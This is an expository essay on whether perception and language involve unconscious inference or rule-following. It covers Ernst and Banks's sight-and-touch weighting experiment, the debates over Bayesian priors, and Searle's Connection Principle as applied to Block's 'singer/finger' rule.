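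### Weighting two noisy estimates

Suppose someone looks at an object while holding it, and vision gives a height of 55 millimetres while touch gives 50. Both estimates are noisy, so they would vary if the person judged the object again. The standard deviation, which measures this spread, is 2 millimetres for vision and 4 for touch. The variance is the square of the standard deviation.

If the errors of the two senses are independent and follow the usual bell curve, and if all heights were equally likely beforehand, the most probable height is a weighted average. Each sense gets a weight in proportion to 1/variance. With v and t for the standard deviations of vision and touch,

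weight of vision = (1/v²) / (1/v² + 1/t²).

In the example, 1/v² is 0.25 and 1/t² is 0.0625, so vision gets a weight of 0.8 and touch gets 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 50, or 54 millimetres. These weights also give the smallest spread of any weighted average.

| Method | Weight of vision | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch alone | 0 | 50 mm | 4 mm |
| Vision alone | 1 | 55 mm | 2 mm |
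| Plain average | 0.5 | 52.5 mm | 2.24 mm |
| Weighting by 1/variance | 0.8 | 54 mm | 1.79 mm |

A plain average is worse here than ignoring touch, so a second source of information helps only if one uses it sensibly. If blur raises the standard deviation of vision to 4 millimetres, the two senses become equally reliable, so each gets a weight of 0.5 and the best estimate moves to 52.5 millimetres.

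### The bar under the mirror

Ernst and Banks (2002) tested whether people combine sight and touch in this way. Four people looked into a mirror at a three-dimensional image of a horizontal bar. Each kept one hand hidden under the mirror, with the thumb and index finger in two devices that pushed back as a real bar would. The experimenters could therefore make the bar look one height and feel another. They could also make vision less reliable by scattering the dots that made up the image in depth, over a range of up to 6 centimetres.

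They first measured each sense alone. People saw or felt two bars, each for one second, and said which was taller. One bar was always 55 millimetres high. The threshold was the difference in height that people judged correctly 84 per cent of the time. It was about 4.7 millimetres for touch, and for vision about 2.2 millimetres with a clear image and 11 with the noisiest one. With these figures, the formula gives vision a weight of about 0.82 with the clear image and 0.15 with the noisiest.

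Then the same people looked at and felt the bars at the same time. In one bar of each pair, the seen and felt heights differed by 0, 3 or 6 millimetres. Suppose a bar has a seen height of 58 millimetres and a felt height of 52, and a person judges it equal to a bar whose seen and felt heights are both 57. That judgement is five-sixths of the way from the felt height to the seen height, so the weight of vision is 0.83.

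The weights fell as the noise increased, much as the formula predicted. People using both senses also told heights apart about as finely as predicted, and more finely than with either sense alone. The thresholds for the separate senses had already fixed the model's predictions, so there was little room to adjust it to fit these results. Because the noise changed at random from trial to trial, people's weights must have adjusted within the second that each bar was present.

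These results help explain why vision often seems to dominate touch. In an older experiment, people grasped a square while looking at it through a lens that made it appear rectangular, and the shape they perceived depended almost entirely on what they saw. Ernst and Banks think vision dominates in such cases because it is usually the less noisy sense. In their experiment, people relied mostly on touch when the image was noisiest.

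None of the four people noticed that the seen and felt heights ever differed.

### Later successes and failures

Four people is a small sample, but others have found similar results. Helbig and Ernst (2007), in *Optimal integration of shape information from vision and touch*, extended the finding from size to shape. Allen and Goldreich (2026), in *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, studied two cues within touch. When someone holds a disc by its edge between thumb and finger, both the gap between the fingers and the dent that the curved rim makes in the skin are cues to its size. Allen and Goldreich concluded that people combined the two cues optimally, rather than using only the better one or taking a plain average.

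Other experiments have matched the predictions less closely. In the preregistered study *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation*, Meijer, Veselič and colleagues (2019) had 36 people locate sights and sounds. The spread of answers shrank as predicted, but people gave vision too much weight. Arnold, Petrie and colleagues (2019), in *Suboptimal human multisensory cue combination*, also combined sights with sounds and found a smaller gain in precision than the formula predicts. In *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements*, people judged weight more precisely with sight and touch together than with the better of the two alone, but the gain was again smaller than predicted, and six of the 30 people did better with a single cue than with both.

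It also seems to matter whether people see and feel the object in the same place. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) describe nearly optimal combination of sight and touch when they do. The title of a more recent paper, *Amputees but not healthy subjects optimally integrate non-spatially matched visuo-tactile stimuli*, says that healthy people do not combine the two optimally when the places differ.

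The example above makes the findings of Meijer and colleagues less surprising. Raising the weight of vision from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the standard deviation only from 1.79 to 1.84 millimetres. A person can therefore use clearly wrong weights and lose almost no precision, so an experiment that measures only precision could easily miss the error.

So people rely more on the more reliable sense, at least in many tasks, but the exact formula holds only in some. The formula would fail if the brain misjudged its own noise, used a rougher rule, or took into account that the sight and the sound might come from different things.

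### The same answer without calculating a weight

The brain may not use the formula even where it fits perfectly. Ernst and Banks point out that the brain doesn't need to calculate a variance or a weight. Suppose some neurons respond to seen height and others to felt height, and each responds most to one height and less to others nearby. If the brain multiplies the responses of neurons tuned to the same height, the height with the largest product is the combined estimate. This table applies the idea to the example, with each neuron's response as a fraction of its maximum.

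| Preferred height | Vision neuron | Touch neuron | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mm | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 52 mm | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| 53 mm | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 54 mm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 55 mm | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 56 mm | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The peak is at 54 millimetres, as before. Blurring the image would spread the vision neurons' responses more widely, which would move the peak towards the felt height without a separate step to adjust the weights. The fly's T4 cells show that a neuron can do something close to multiplication.

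Here again, at least two algorithms compute the same function. One works out variances, turns them into weights and takes a weighted average, while the other multiplies responses and finds the peak. A big enough table of stored answers would be a third. The four people's judgements fit all three.

The experiment also doesn't test the prior, an important part of Bayes' rule. In the formula, all heights are equally likely beforehand, so the prior doesn't affect the estimate. Weighting sight and touch well is therefore not evidence that the brain stores assumptions about the world, which is what the argument from ambiguous images was supposed to establish.

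### Are the priors real?

We need other experiments to test for priors, and people disagree about how to interpret the results. Rescorla, a realist, thinks that when a Bayesian model explains a lot, we have good reason to believe that something like its prior, likelihood and posterior exists in the mind and causes what the person sees. The probabilities could be implicit in the activity of many neurons. He doesn't think the brain lists them one by one, which would be impossible for a continuous quantity such as height.

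One of Rescorla's examples is a model of motion perception in which the visual system has a prior expectation that things move slowly. In a low-contrast image the evidence about speed is poor, so this prior has more influence and the object should seem slower. Low-contrast patterns do seem to move more slowly, and the same prior explains several other illusions. A similar prior may explain why people moving through a virtual scene tend to overshoot a target, and overshoot it further when the scene gives them less information about their own speed. Rescorla compares believing in such priors because the models succeed to believing in subatomic particles because physics succeeds.

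Instrumentalists use the same models to describe the brain as if it applied Bayes' rule, without claiming that it does. Colombo and Seriès relate Bayesian models to Marr's levels of analysis. A model at the top level describes the problem the brain solves but leaves open how the brain arrives at its answer. Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, add that the Bayesian approach is no simpler, more unifying or more rational than its rivals, so its successes do not justify realism.

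The philosopher Ned Block illustrates the as-if view with pea plants. Experimenters divided each plant's roots between two pots with the same average level of nutrients, steady in one pot and variable in the other. When the average was high, the plants grew more roots in the steady pot, and when it was low, they grew more in the variable one. This roughly matches decision theory, since a plant that would starve on the average level has more to gain from a gamble. But a pea plant has no nervous system and presumably assigns no probabilities. Block thinks our visual systems might similarly have evolved to behave as if they used probabilities, without assigning any.

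Rescorla replies that nobody has produced a Bayesian model of the pea plant, let alone one that predicts its growth in detail or unifies different findings. I think people usually say that the pea plant shows that as-if behaviour is possible, whereas Rescorla wants a worked-out rival before he takes the possibility seriously.

His more specific argument is that priors change when the environment does. In one experiment, people travelled a distance in virtual reality and then tried to reproduce it. Their answers were biased towards the session's average distance, whether the distances were short, medium or long. A realist can say the prior had shifted to match recent experience. People got almost no feedback, so they can't have learned the bias from rewards.

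Block answers that whatever imitates a prior might also imitate a change of prior. Rescorla finds this too vague, but it can be made specific. A system could combine each new distance with a running average of recent ones, giving the new distance four times as much weight. After a session averaging 10 metres, it would reproduce 15 metres as 14, without storing any probabilities. To match a Bayesian model in general, it would also have to give the average more weight when the new distance was harder to judge. A rule that did this reliably in many tasks would be close to what Rescorla means by an implicit prior. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much structure a state needs before it counts as a probability.

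Williams and Drayson argue that the debate treats two separate questions as one. The first is whether a model describes only inputs and outputs or also the mechanism between them. The second is whether we should believe that description. Someone can believe that people's judgements of height depend on reliability, as the formula states, without having a view about the mechanism. This seems the most sensible attitude to Ernst and Banks's results.

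### The charge of flexibility

Realism also depends on the models' successes being genuine. The psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued in 2012 that many are not, because a theorist who is free to choose the prior and the likelihood can fit almost any result after seeing it.

In the size–weight illusion, people lift two objects of equal weight and the smaller one feels heavier. A prior that larger things are heavier should have the opposite effect, so the illusion looks like a counterexample to the Bayesian account. Later researchers nevertheless found a Bayesian model that fits it, by assuming that people estimate the objects' relative densities. That model may be right, but if a prior can explain both an illusion and its reverse, the fit alone is not much evidence that the brain applies Bayes' rule.

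The best answer to this charge is to determine the prior and the likelihood independently of the judgements the model is meant to explain. Ernst and Banks did this for the likelihoods by measuring each sense alone. *Efficient coding connects prior and likelihood function in perceptual Bayesian inference* concedes that Bayes' rule itself constrains neither, and proposes deriving both from how neurons could efficiently represent the statistics of the environment. Its model predicts that some judgements will be biased *away* from the most common values, as people's judgements of orientation are. The charge therefore applies to some Bayesian models but not to the whole approach.

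### Orlandi's biases

In *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception*, Nico Orlandi accepts that the models succeed and describe something real, but denies that there is any inference. On Orlandi's view, a prior is a bias, such as a connection between two groups of neurons that makes one kind of activity likely to follow another. This bias doesn't state that light comes from above, just as a valve doesn't state which way water should flow. Bayesian models also fit the retinal cells of salamanders and rabbits, and few people would say that those cells test hypotheses.

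Orlandi would rather explain perception by studying the environment. A grey dot on a light background looks darker than an identical dot on a dark background. In photographs of natural scenes, bright surroundings usually go with bright objects, because the same strong light falls on both. So a dot in bright surroundings that sends only moderate light to the eye is probably a dark surface. Orlandi argues that we see it as darker because our visual systems fit a world where this is usually true, and that we need not suppose they contain these statistics as a premise.

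Orlandi also argues that priors play a smaller role than people think. Any image is compatible with endlessly many scenes, and something must narrow these down before a prior can help select one. Only the image itself seems able to do that. But if the image can reduce the possibilities to two, such as a bump and a dent, it may also be able to reduce them to one without a prior.

This last step seems to need more support. A bump lit from above and a dent lit from below give the same image, so the image can't favour the bump unless something in the viewer already reflects the fact that light usually comes from above. Orlandi can say that this is a bias, but that leaves open whether a bias that functions as an assumption is an assumption.

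Orlandi's arguments, if they work, count against unconscious reasoning, but much less against unconscious computation. On Piccinini's account, the marble adder computes without having to represent anything, and a visual system full of biases might likewise run an algorithm.

### What ambiguous images leave open

Ritchie (2022), in *Recognizing why vision is inferential*, agrees that vision involves unconscious inference but thinks that ambiguous images are a poor reason to believe it. Ritchie means inductive inference, which uses past experience to reach a conclusion about a new case. The visual system may only need to combine current information, within limits set by its own structure, to settle an ambiguous image.

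The assumption about overhead light fits this description fairly well. Highlights, shadows and the outline of the object easily override it. It also depends on the head's orientation, so tilting your head sideways can make a disc that is light on one side and dark on the other look like a bump or a dent. Ritchie takes this to suggest that vision combines several present cues, including some from the body, rather than relying on a stored belief about the sun.

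Ritchie's own argument starts from recognition. Someone who has seen ospreys before can recognise another one from an unfamiliar angle and in unfamiliar light. To do this, the visual system has to compare the new bird with something it has kept from earlier encounters and generalise across the differences. Theories of recognition differ on the form of what it keeps, but they all include this comparison.

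This puts the gap in the original argument between its third and fourth steps. The visual system must add something to the image, but what it adds could be a premise or just a feature of its wiring. Weighting sight and touch could be a computation, but by Ritchie's standard even perfect weighting would not be induction, because both estimates come from the present moment.

### Transfer and neural coding

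If a prior is a distinct state, and not just part of a learned response to certain images, changing it in one task should change people's judgements in other tasks that use it. Adams, Graf and Ernst tested this in 2004. They had people touch shapes while looking at them, and what people felt and saw together implied that the light was coming from an unusual direction. People's perception of shaded shapes changed to match, and so did their judgements in a different task, where they decided which side of a bar was lighter.

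This is good evidence against a table of stored responses to images. It doesn't decide between Rescorla and Orlandi, because a single adjustable bias that affected both tasks would also transfer. Ritchie makes much the same point about flexible constraints. A stricter test would be to teach people a prior with clear images, get them used to blur in another task, and then blur the original images. If the brain has separate states for the prior and the noise, people's judgements should shift towards the prior by the right amount straight away, whereas if it has learned only responses, they would need practice first.

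The brain itself could provide more direct evidence. On one theory, the pattern of firing across a group of neurons encodes both an estimate and its uncertainty. In a simple version, more spikes in total mean less uncertainty. On another theory, a neuron's fluctuating voltage acts as a series of samples, and wider fluctuations mean more uncertainty. Rescorla wrote in 2024 that such theories were biologically plausible but that none was yet well confirmed. To support realism, researchers would need to find a signal that tracks uncertainty and show that the brain uses it, ideally by altering the signal and seeing the weights change. No experiment on human judgements of size is comparable to the one that removed the multiplying step from the fly's T4 cells. Allen and Goldreich compared different ways of combining cues, but their evidence is behavioural, so it can't distinguish calculating weights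 from multiplying responses.

### Knowing that it is an illusion

Whatever the process is, new information changes it much less than it changes conscious reasoning. Someone who averages two readings on paper and then learns that one tape measure has stretched will throw out that reading. The Müller-Lyer illusion, however, persists even when the viewer knows about it. Likewise, the two grey dots still look different to someone who knows they are identical, and the shaded disc looks like a bump even though the reader can feel that the page is flat.

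Orlandi takes this persistence as a sign of bias, since biases respond to changes in the environment and hardly at all to argument. However, the lighting experiment shows that perception can respond to contrary evidence when enough of it arrives through the senses. A realist can say that the visual system revises its assumptions in response to what the person sees and touches, but has no access to what she believes. Both accounts therefore predict that illusions will persist. Their persistence is better evidence for something both accounts accept, that the person herself isn't drawing the conclusion, because if she were, she could withdraw it.

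People often break the rules of probability in conscious judgement. For example, seeing a random number beforehand will pull their estimate of the distance from Los Angeles to San Francisco towards that number. Rescorla points out that doing badly on explicit questions about probability is no evidence against Bayesian processes that people can't notice, just as failing a logic class doesn't show that a student never reasons deductively. A person might weight sight and touch almost perfectly without being able to explain why the more reliable measurement should count for more.

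Awareness may still matter when the senses disagree badly. Ernst and Banks kept the seen and felt heights within 11 per cent of each other, and both senses always influenced the judgement. They suggest that the brain might disregard one sense altogether if the conflict were larger, and they wondered whether this happens when people become aware of the conflict.

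## "Singer" and "finger": whether people follow rules they could never state

People don't choose how much weight to give to sight and touch, so it is fairly easy to accept that something in them does the weighting. Speaking is different, because people do it themselves and can do it wrongly. Many English speakers pronounce the "g" in "finger" but not in "singer", and few could say why. (Some speakers, for example in parts of northern England, pronounce it in both.) Those who make this distinction behave as if they knew a rule, but it is less clear that they follow one.

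The philosopher Ned Block used this example in 1990, in a commentary on Searle's *Consciousness, Explanatory Inversion and Cognitive Science*. He calls the "ng" in "finger" hard and the "ng" in "singer" soft. His rule is that the "ng" in a word ending in "nger" is soft if the word comes from a verb ending in "ng", and hard otherwise. "Singer" comes from "sing", but there is no verb "to fing". The rule is a simplification, since "danger" and "ginger" have neither sound, but it is right about "hanger", "anger" and "longer".

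Speakers might simply have memorised how each word sounds. To test this, Block suggests telling someone that "to bling" means to look under tables, and asking what to call a person who blings. Speakers answer "blinger", with a soft "ng", and they can't have memorised a word that they have never heard. But there are other procedures besides a list and Block's rule:

| Procedure | finger | singer | longer | blinger |
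|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall each word from a memorised list | hard | soft | hard | no answer |
| Add "-er" and leave the rest of the word alone | hard | soft | soft (wrong) | soft |
| Copy a familiar word that sounds similar | hard | soft | hard | soft, if the word is "singer" |
| Apply Block's rule | hard | soft | hard | soft |

"Blinger" counts against the list, and "longer" counts against the second procedure, unless it has exceptions. Copying is harder to rule out. One test would be to tell some people that a blinger is a person who blings, and others that it is a kind of fish. If people follow Block's rule, they should pronounce the fish's name with a hard "ng", because it doesn't come from a verb, but people who go by sound alone should pronounce both words the same way.

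Block admits there is no strong evidence that speakers have the rule stored inside them. He and Searle disagree about whether this is possible.

### Searle's dog and the marks of following a rule

Searle uses the example of his dog Ludwig, who is good at catching tennis balls that bounce off a wall. According to Searle, cognitive scientists would say that Ludwig unconsciously follows a rule to jump so that the ball's angle of reflection equals its angle of incidence, and to put his mouth at a point on a parabola. The parabola's shape depends on the speed of impact and the ball's elasticity, minus the loss from air friction.

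This is a bit of a caricature, since dogs chasing Frisbees seem to use a much simpler method based on how the image moves. But Searle's objection would apply to that method too, because Ludwig couldn't become aware of it either. In Searle's view, Ludwig is trying to catch the ball and jumps to where he thinks it will be, and the rest of the explanation involves neurons and muscles but no further thinking.

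Searle contrasts Ludwig with a clear case of following a rule, his own driving on the left in England. He lists eight features of such cases. The last column of this table applies them to the speaker who says "singer" and "blinger".

| Mark | Driving on the left | Saying "singer" and "blinger" |
|---|---|---|
| The content of the rule helps cause the behaviour | Yes | Disputed |
| The rule sets a standard of right and wrong for the agent | Yes | Partly: a hard "singer" sounds wrong to her |
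| It matters which of several equivalent rules the agent follows | Yes | Disputed |
| The agent is conscious of the rule or could be | Yes | Disputed |
| The agent has the concepts in the rule | Yes | Not if she is too young to know what a verb is |
| The agent can break the rule | Yes | Yes, she can say a hard "singer" on purpose |
| Other considerations can override the rule | Yes, for example a pothole | Yes, for example when she imitates an accent |
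| The rule operates over the same time as the behaviour | Yes | Unknown |

Searle says that explanations like the one about Ludwig's catch clearly include only the first and third marks, and he doubts that anything could have those two without the others. The speaker falls between the driver and the dog. She can break the pattern and hear when someone else breaks it, but she does both by ear, one word at a time.

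Searle illustrates the third mark with the rule "keep the steering wheel nearest the centre of the road". In a British car, this produces the same driving as "drive on the left", but Searle says he follows only the second rule. We could check by lending him a French car, with the wheel on the other side. If he were following the rule about the wheel, he would drive on the right. The fish called a blinger tests the speaker in a similar way. It could show which rule describes her speech more accurately, but not whether the content of that rule guides her.

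### The Connection Principle

Searle's case depends mostly on the fourth mark. He holds that every unconscious mental state that is about something must be accessible to consciousness, at least in principle, and he calls this the Connection Principle. González-Castán (1999), in *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*, goes through most of the argument for it, which runs roughly as follows:

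1. Some states really are about something, as a person's thirst is about water. Others are so only in a manner of speaking, as when people call a dry lawn thirsty.
2. A state that really is about something presents it under a particular aspect. A person who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H₂O, although water is H₂O.
3. While a state is unconscious, the only facts about it are facts about neurons.
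4. Nothing at the level of neurons makes a state a desire for water and not a desire for H₂O.
5. So an unconscious state can have an aspect only because the brain is able to produce a conscious thought with that aspect.

Someone who is asleep can still believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, because she can think so consciously when she wakes up. The processes that regulate her heartbeat could never become conscious thoughts, so Searle thinks they are not mental. He thinks the same is true of rules like the one for "singer".

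In *Matter, Levels, and Consciousness*, the computer scientist Jerry Hobbs complains that Searle repeats the third step without arguing for it. Geological faults, immune systems and nations consist entirely of matter, but they still exist, and scientists use them to explain things. A level of symbols and rules might exist in the brain in the same way. Hobbs also suggests that an unconscious rule could really be about something because of its place in a large system of similar rules, some of which people know and often state. On this view, a state is a desire for water because of how it connects with other states, such as beliefs about taps and rain, and these connections exist whether or not anyone is conscious of them.

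Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, makes a similar point about aspects. He takes them to be what other philosophers call descriptions, and finds no good reason in Searle's book why there couldn't be unconscious ones. He also imagines researchers who find that one state of a spider's nervous system represents the location of a fly in the web, another the best route to it, and a third the second-best route. For Searle, these states can be about the fly only if the spider is conscious, and Searle says he has no idea whether fleas, crabs or snails are. So the researchers could know everything the states do for the spider and still not know whether they were about the fly. This seems awkward for Searle, although he could answer that some facts are just hard to find out.

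Dennett also points out how much Searle gives up to keep representations out of the unconscious brain. To avoid a middle level of description, Searle says that even the heart has no function apart from the value people place on some of its effects. On this view, an aeroplane's wings are for flying because engineers meant them to be, but an eagle's wings are not for flying. Anyone who accepts this also has to reject Piccinini's account of computation, which relies on natural mechanisms having functions.

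### "Accessible in principle"

It is also unclear what "in principle" means. Searle allows that brain damage or repression can keep a mental state from becoming conscious. People with blindsight, for example, respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. Block imagines a species of Less Conscious People, who want water but have a blockage that stops them from ever becoming aware of this desire. As Block understands him, Searle would say that their desire is still accessible in principle. They are in the same brain state as we are when we want water, and in us that state can become conscious.

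Block then imagines More Conscious People, who are aware of using the "nger" rule. When they use it, they are in the same brain state that we are in when we say "singer". By the same reasoning, we follow the rule too, but a blockage keeps us from being aware of it. Anyone could tell a similar story about any unconscious rule, so the Connection Principle would not exclude any of them.

Searle could reply that blindsight is a real deficit, whereas the More Conscious Person is hypothetical. "Accessible in principle" would then mean something like "accessible in a healthy human being". This would exclude the "nger" rule, but it is hard to see why whether a state is mental should depend on what is normal in one species.

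Block also asks what Searle means by "conscious". A state might be conscious because the person can report it and reason with it, or because there is something it is like to be in it, and a state could be conscious in one sense but not the other. In one experiment, people listened to a different programme in each ear and attended to only one. They could report little about the unattended programme except details such as whether the voice was male or female, yet it affected how they understood ambiguous sentences in the other. Block asks how Searle knows that there is nothing it is like to understand the unattended programme. Searle replies that he means only states of awareness, and that Block confuses inattention with unconsciousness. He argues that a driver on "automatic pilot" is still dimly aware of the road, because otherwise he would crash.

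Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, argue that Searle hasn't found a version of the principle that is both plausible and in conflict with cognitive science. They imagine a pill that lets people observe all the mental processes by which they use language. Anyone could then find out the rules of English by asking a speaker, but this would not refute linguists' theories. So a linguist can accept that the rules could become conscious. She can also accept that someone has conscious thoughts with the same content as the unconscious rule, as Block did when he wrote it down.

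The principle conflicts with linguistics only if it requires that each particular unconscious state could itself have been conscious. Fodor and Lepore doubt this, because becoming conscious may change what a state does so much that it is no longer the same state. When people have a word on the tip of their tongue, their guesses tend to have the right first letter, number of syllables and stress. One theory is that each word has a level of activity, which affects the person's guesses when it is below a threshold and makes her aware of the word, and able to say it, when it is above. Fodor and Lepore give the analogy of a whisper and a shout, which can have the same content, although a particular whisper probably couldn't have been a shout.

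They admit that this is a technical objection, and Searle's answer mostly avoids it. In a passage that González-Castán quotes, he compares an unconscious mental state to a poison. A substance can be poisonous without poisoning anybody, because its structure enables it to poison people. Similarly, he writes, "Talk of unconscious mental states is talk of the causal powers of the system." If unconscious beliefs are causal powers rather than hidden objects, we don't need to ask whether a belief remains the same object when it becomes conscious.

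This answer weakens the principle, though. González-Castán points out that a seed has the power to produce a tree, but nobody calls the seed an unconscious tree, so Searle still has to explain why the power to produce conscious thoughts makes a brain state mental. If he means only that the brain contains structures that let people think and speak, no cognitive scientist would disagree.

Whatever makes the speaker say "blinger" with a soft "ng" may also make "singer" with a hard "ng" sound wrong to her. If so, it can cause conscious thoughts. Searle would have to say that these thoughts are about how a word sounds, not about verbs. After reading Block, she can think about verbs and "nger" words, but then she is conscious of the rule as a topic, while the state that controls her speech remains unconscious. Searle uses a similar distinction to explain how rules can remain deeply unconscious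 when linguists know about them. Schröder (2010) argues in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle* that the distinction doesn't explain this.

### Knowledge that isn't belief

Searle also thinks that unconscious rules often explain nothing. Before the American election of 1996, he believed that Clinton would win if he carried California. Polls persuaded him that Clinton would, so he concluded that Clinton would win. Logicians call this form of inference modus ponens. According to Searle, the two beliefs were enough for him to see that the conclusion followed, and the rule merely describes inferences that are already valid. If he had needed the rule, he would presumably have needed another rule for applying it, and so on without end.

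This is persuasive about logic, but it doesn't apply to "blinger". The soft "ng" doesn't follow from "bling" and "-er" the way Clinton's victory follows from the two beliefs. People who pronounce "singer" with a hard "ng" are not being unreasonable, so something else must differ between them and the people who use a soft one.

The philosopher Martin Davies, whom Searle quotes, suggests what that something might be. He thinks a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if its inputs and outputs represent things and all the steps that fit the rule have the same causal explanation. A person with a separate memory for each word would fail this test, but a person would pass if one mechanism softened the "ng" in every "nger" word formed from a verb. If that person moved to a place where people say these words differently, we might expect their "singer", "hanger" and "ringer" all to change together.

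Searle objects that the vestibulo-ocular reflex also meets Davies's criterion. This reflex keeps the image steady by turning the eyes about 10 degrees to the left when the head turns 10 degrees to the right. He sees no more reason to call this mental than to call digestion mental. That seems right if the question is whether anyone follows a rule, since the reflex doesn't set a standard that the person tries to meet. But the criterion is useful for identifying which algorithm a system runs, because it distinguishes a general procedure from a table of stored answers.

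Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, suggests a way to accept such states without calling them beliefs. He calls a state subdoxastic if it helps to cause beliefs but isn't one. In one of his examples, men looked at two nearly identical photographs of a woman, in one of which the experimenter had enlarged her pupils. The men found her more attractive in that photograph but couldn't say why. Something in them registered the size of her pupils and affected what they believed about her, but Stich doesn't think they believed her pupils were larger.

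According to Stich, beliefs differ from subdoxastic states because people can normally report what they believe and can combine a belief with almost any other belief to reach a new one. Suppose a friend promises to pay the speaker £10 if English pronunciation ever depends on whether a word comes from a verb. If she believed Block's rule, she would conclude that her friend owed her £10. But the state that produces her soft "singer" doesn't lead her to that conclusion, because it is cut off from the rest of her reasoning.

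The two differences usually go together. Declan Smithies, in a 2019 post also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, argues that when they don't, access to consciousness is the one that matters. If the speaker was ready to judge the rule true but didn't ask for the money, she would be irrational, which suggests that she did believe the rule. She would also be irrational if she asked for the money with no inclination to judge the rule true. Smithies therefore agrees with Searle that beliefs must be accessible to consciousness, but he thinks that subdoxastic states also represent things, without having to meet standards of rationality. On this view, the speaker has a representation of the rule (if the evidence supports one), but holding it is neither rational nor irrational.

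### Whether a brain can calculate

Some critics object to making the brain the subject of the sentence "her brain works out how to say 'blinger'". In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), Bennett and Hacker, a neuroscientist and a philosopher who draws on Wittgenstein, say that only a whole human being, or something that behaves like one, can think, infer or calculate. They call saying that a brain does so the mereological fallacy, which means applying to a part a word that makes sense only for the whole, like saying that an aeroplane's engines fly. To calculate in the literal sense, they argue, one must grasp many concepts, know many rules and understand various operations, which no brain does.

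They also make fun of the linguist Noam Chomsky, who said that people "cognize" the principles of grammar. They write that "cognizing is just like knowing", except that a person who cognizes something can't say what it is, doesn't recognise it when told, never learned it and can't forget it.

Dennett replies that parts of the brain do things strikingly similar to guessing and deciding, and that this justifies stretching the words. He says a small child can "sort of believe" that her father is a doctor, and part of a brain can sort of believe there is an open door ahead. Balderas Rosas (2014) explains in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* that the psychological properties Dennett attributes to the brain's parts become simpler and simpler. Bennett and Hacker answer that the child earns the description by what she says and does, such as pointing to her father's office when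 someone asks where the doctor is, and that no part of a brain can point. They say a brain is at least as similar to an ocean, since both are grey and wrinkled and have currents.

The joke is unfair to Dennett because the similarity he means helps researchers predict what the brain will do, while the similarity to an ocean doesn't. Searle objects on other grounds. He thinks the brain is part of a person's body, not part of the person, so he sees no fallacy about parts and wholes, and he accepts that brains are conscious.

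More importantly, Bennett and Hacker's argument doesn't count against the kind of computation the marble adder performs. They say that a slide rule produces the result of a calculation "without anyone or anything literally calculating". They could say the same about the speaker's brain, and a scientist could agree and still look for the procedure that produces the soft "ng".

The philosophers Kirk Ludwig and Wade Munroe argue for a similar position in more detail in *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement* (2020). They first explain when moving from one thought to another counts as an inference. If the word "salt" makes someone think of pepper, they have not inferred anything. A person who infers takes the premises to support the conclusion, perhaps wrongly, and draws the conclusion for that reason. So if the visual system makes inferences that the person doesn't, it must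 contain an agent that takes premises to support conclusions.

Their main example is Emmert's law, according to which an object's perceived size is proportional to its perceived distance multiplied by the angle it takes up in the eye. If two bars take up the same angle but one looks 50% farther away, it should also look 50% longer. This helps to explain the Ponzo illusion, in which the upper of two equal bars drawn across a picture of a railway track looks longer. To infer a length from this law, an agent would need the concepts of angle, distance and multiplication. Vision scientists have these concepts, because they can also use them to solve other problems, but nothing suggests that the visual system can do so.

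Ludwig and Munroe add a dilemma for the view that a small agent in the visual system infers lengths. If the agent's inferences depend on still smaller agents, the series never ends. If we can explain its inferences without any more inferences, we could have explained the person's perception that way, without the agent. The second half of this argument needs more support. We can explain a research team's solution to a problem by describing how its members reasoned, and this is still worth doing even if neuroscientists can explain each member's reasoning. But we have other evidence that the members reason, whereas the only evidence for the small agent is that it would explain what the person sees.

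They accept instead that a process can be "ratiomorphic", meaning that its causes and effects have the same structure as a piece of reasoning. Such a process usually gives the person a useful picture of the world, although nothing in it means anything to the system itself. They think that talk of unconscious inference is mainly a helpful way to find such structures and predict illusions, but they also say that the structure explains how the mechanism works. A process whose causal steps match those of a procedure is close to what most people mean by a process that runs an algorithm.

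### What follows if nobody follows the rule

Even if Searle is right that nobody follows the "nger" rule, saying "blinger" could still involve computation, and he doesn't claim otherwise. In his reply to the commentators, he writes that the question "remains open" whether brain processes are partly computational, and that this is logically independent of his main argument. He can explain what his own computer is doing by saying which text editor it is running, and he grants that someone might hope to discover the same kind of fact about the brain. He doubts that they will, chiefly because he thinks computation exists only relative to an observer, an objection that doesn't depend on whether the speaker could become aware of the rule.

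If Searle is right, cognitive scientists lose one kind of explanation. The rule "keep left" explains Searle's driving because he knows it and means to obey it, but a rule about softening the "ng" would not explain a speaker's pronunciation in this way. Scientists would have to describe the mechanism in the speaker that makes "singer" and "finger" sound different, and how it works. Hobbs says that cognitive scientists never wanted explanations like the one about driving. They treat unconscious rules as a step towards describing the mechanism, and would have no use for unconscious rules that no physical system could carry out.

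The speaker says "blinger" without applying a rule about verbs. Something in her may still go through the steps of Block's rule, or it may find a similar word and copy its sound. These are different algorithms, and the fish called a blinger could help show which is closer to the truth. The speaker couldn't tell by introspection, because in either case she would notice only that the word sounds right.

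## Adding 3 and 2: remembering the answer or counting without noticing

When a woman is asked what 3 + 2 is, she says "five" in less than a second. Unlike the speaker who says "blinger", she can tell us how she got the answer. She says she just remembered it. Psychologists largely accepted such reports for decades, but some now think that she counted too fast to notice.

Young children do count. In 1972 the psychologists Groen and Parkman timed first graders on sums no larger than 5 + 4. The children took about 410 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) longer for each unit of the smaller number. We would expect this if they started from the larger number and counted on, so that 4 + 2 and 2 + 4 both took two counts ("five, six"). But they answered doubles such as 3 + 3 quickly whatever the size of the numbers, so Groen and Parkman concluded that the children remembered those answers.

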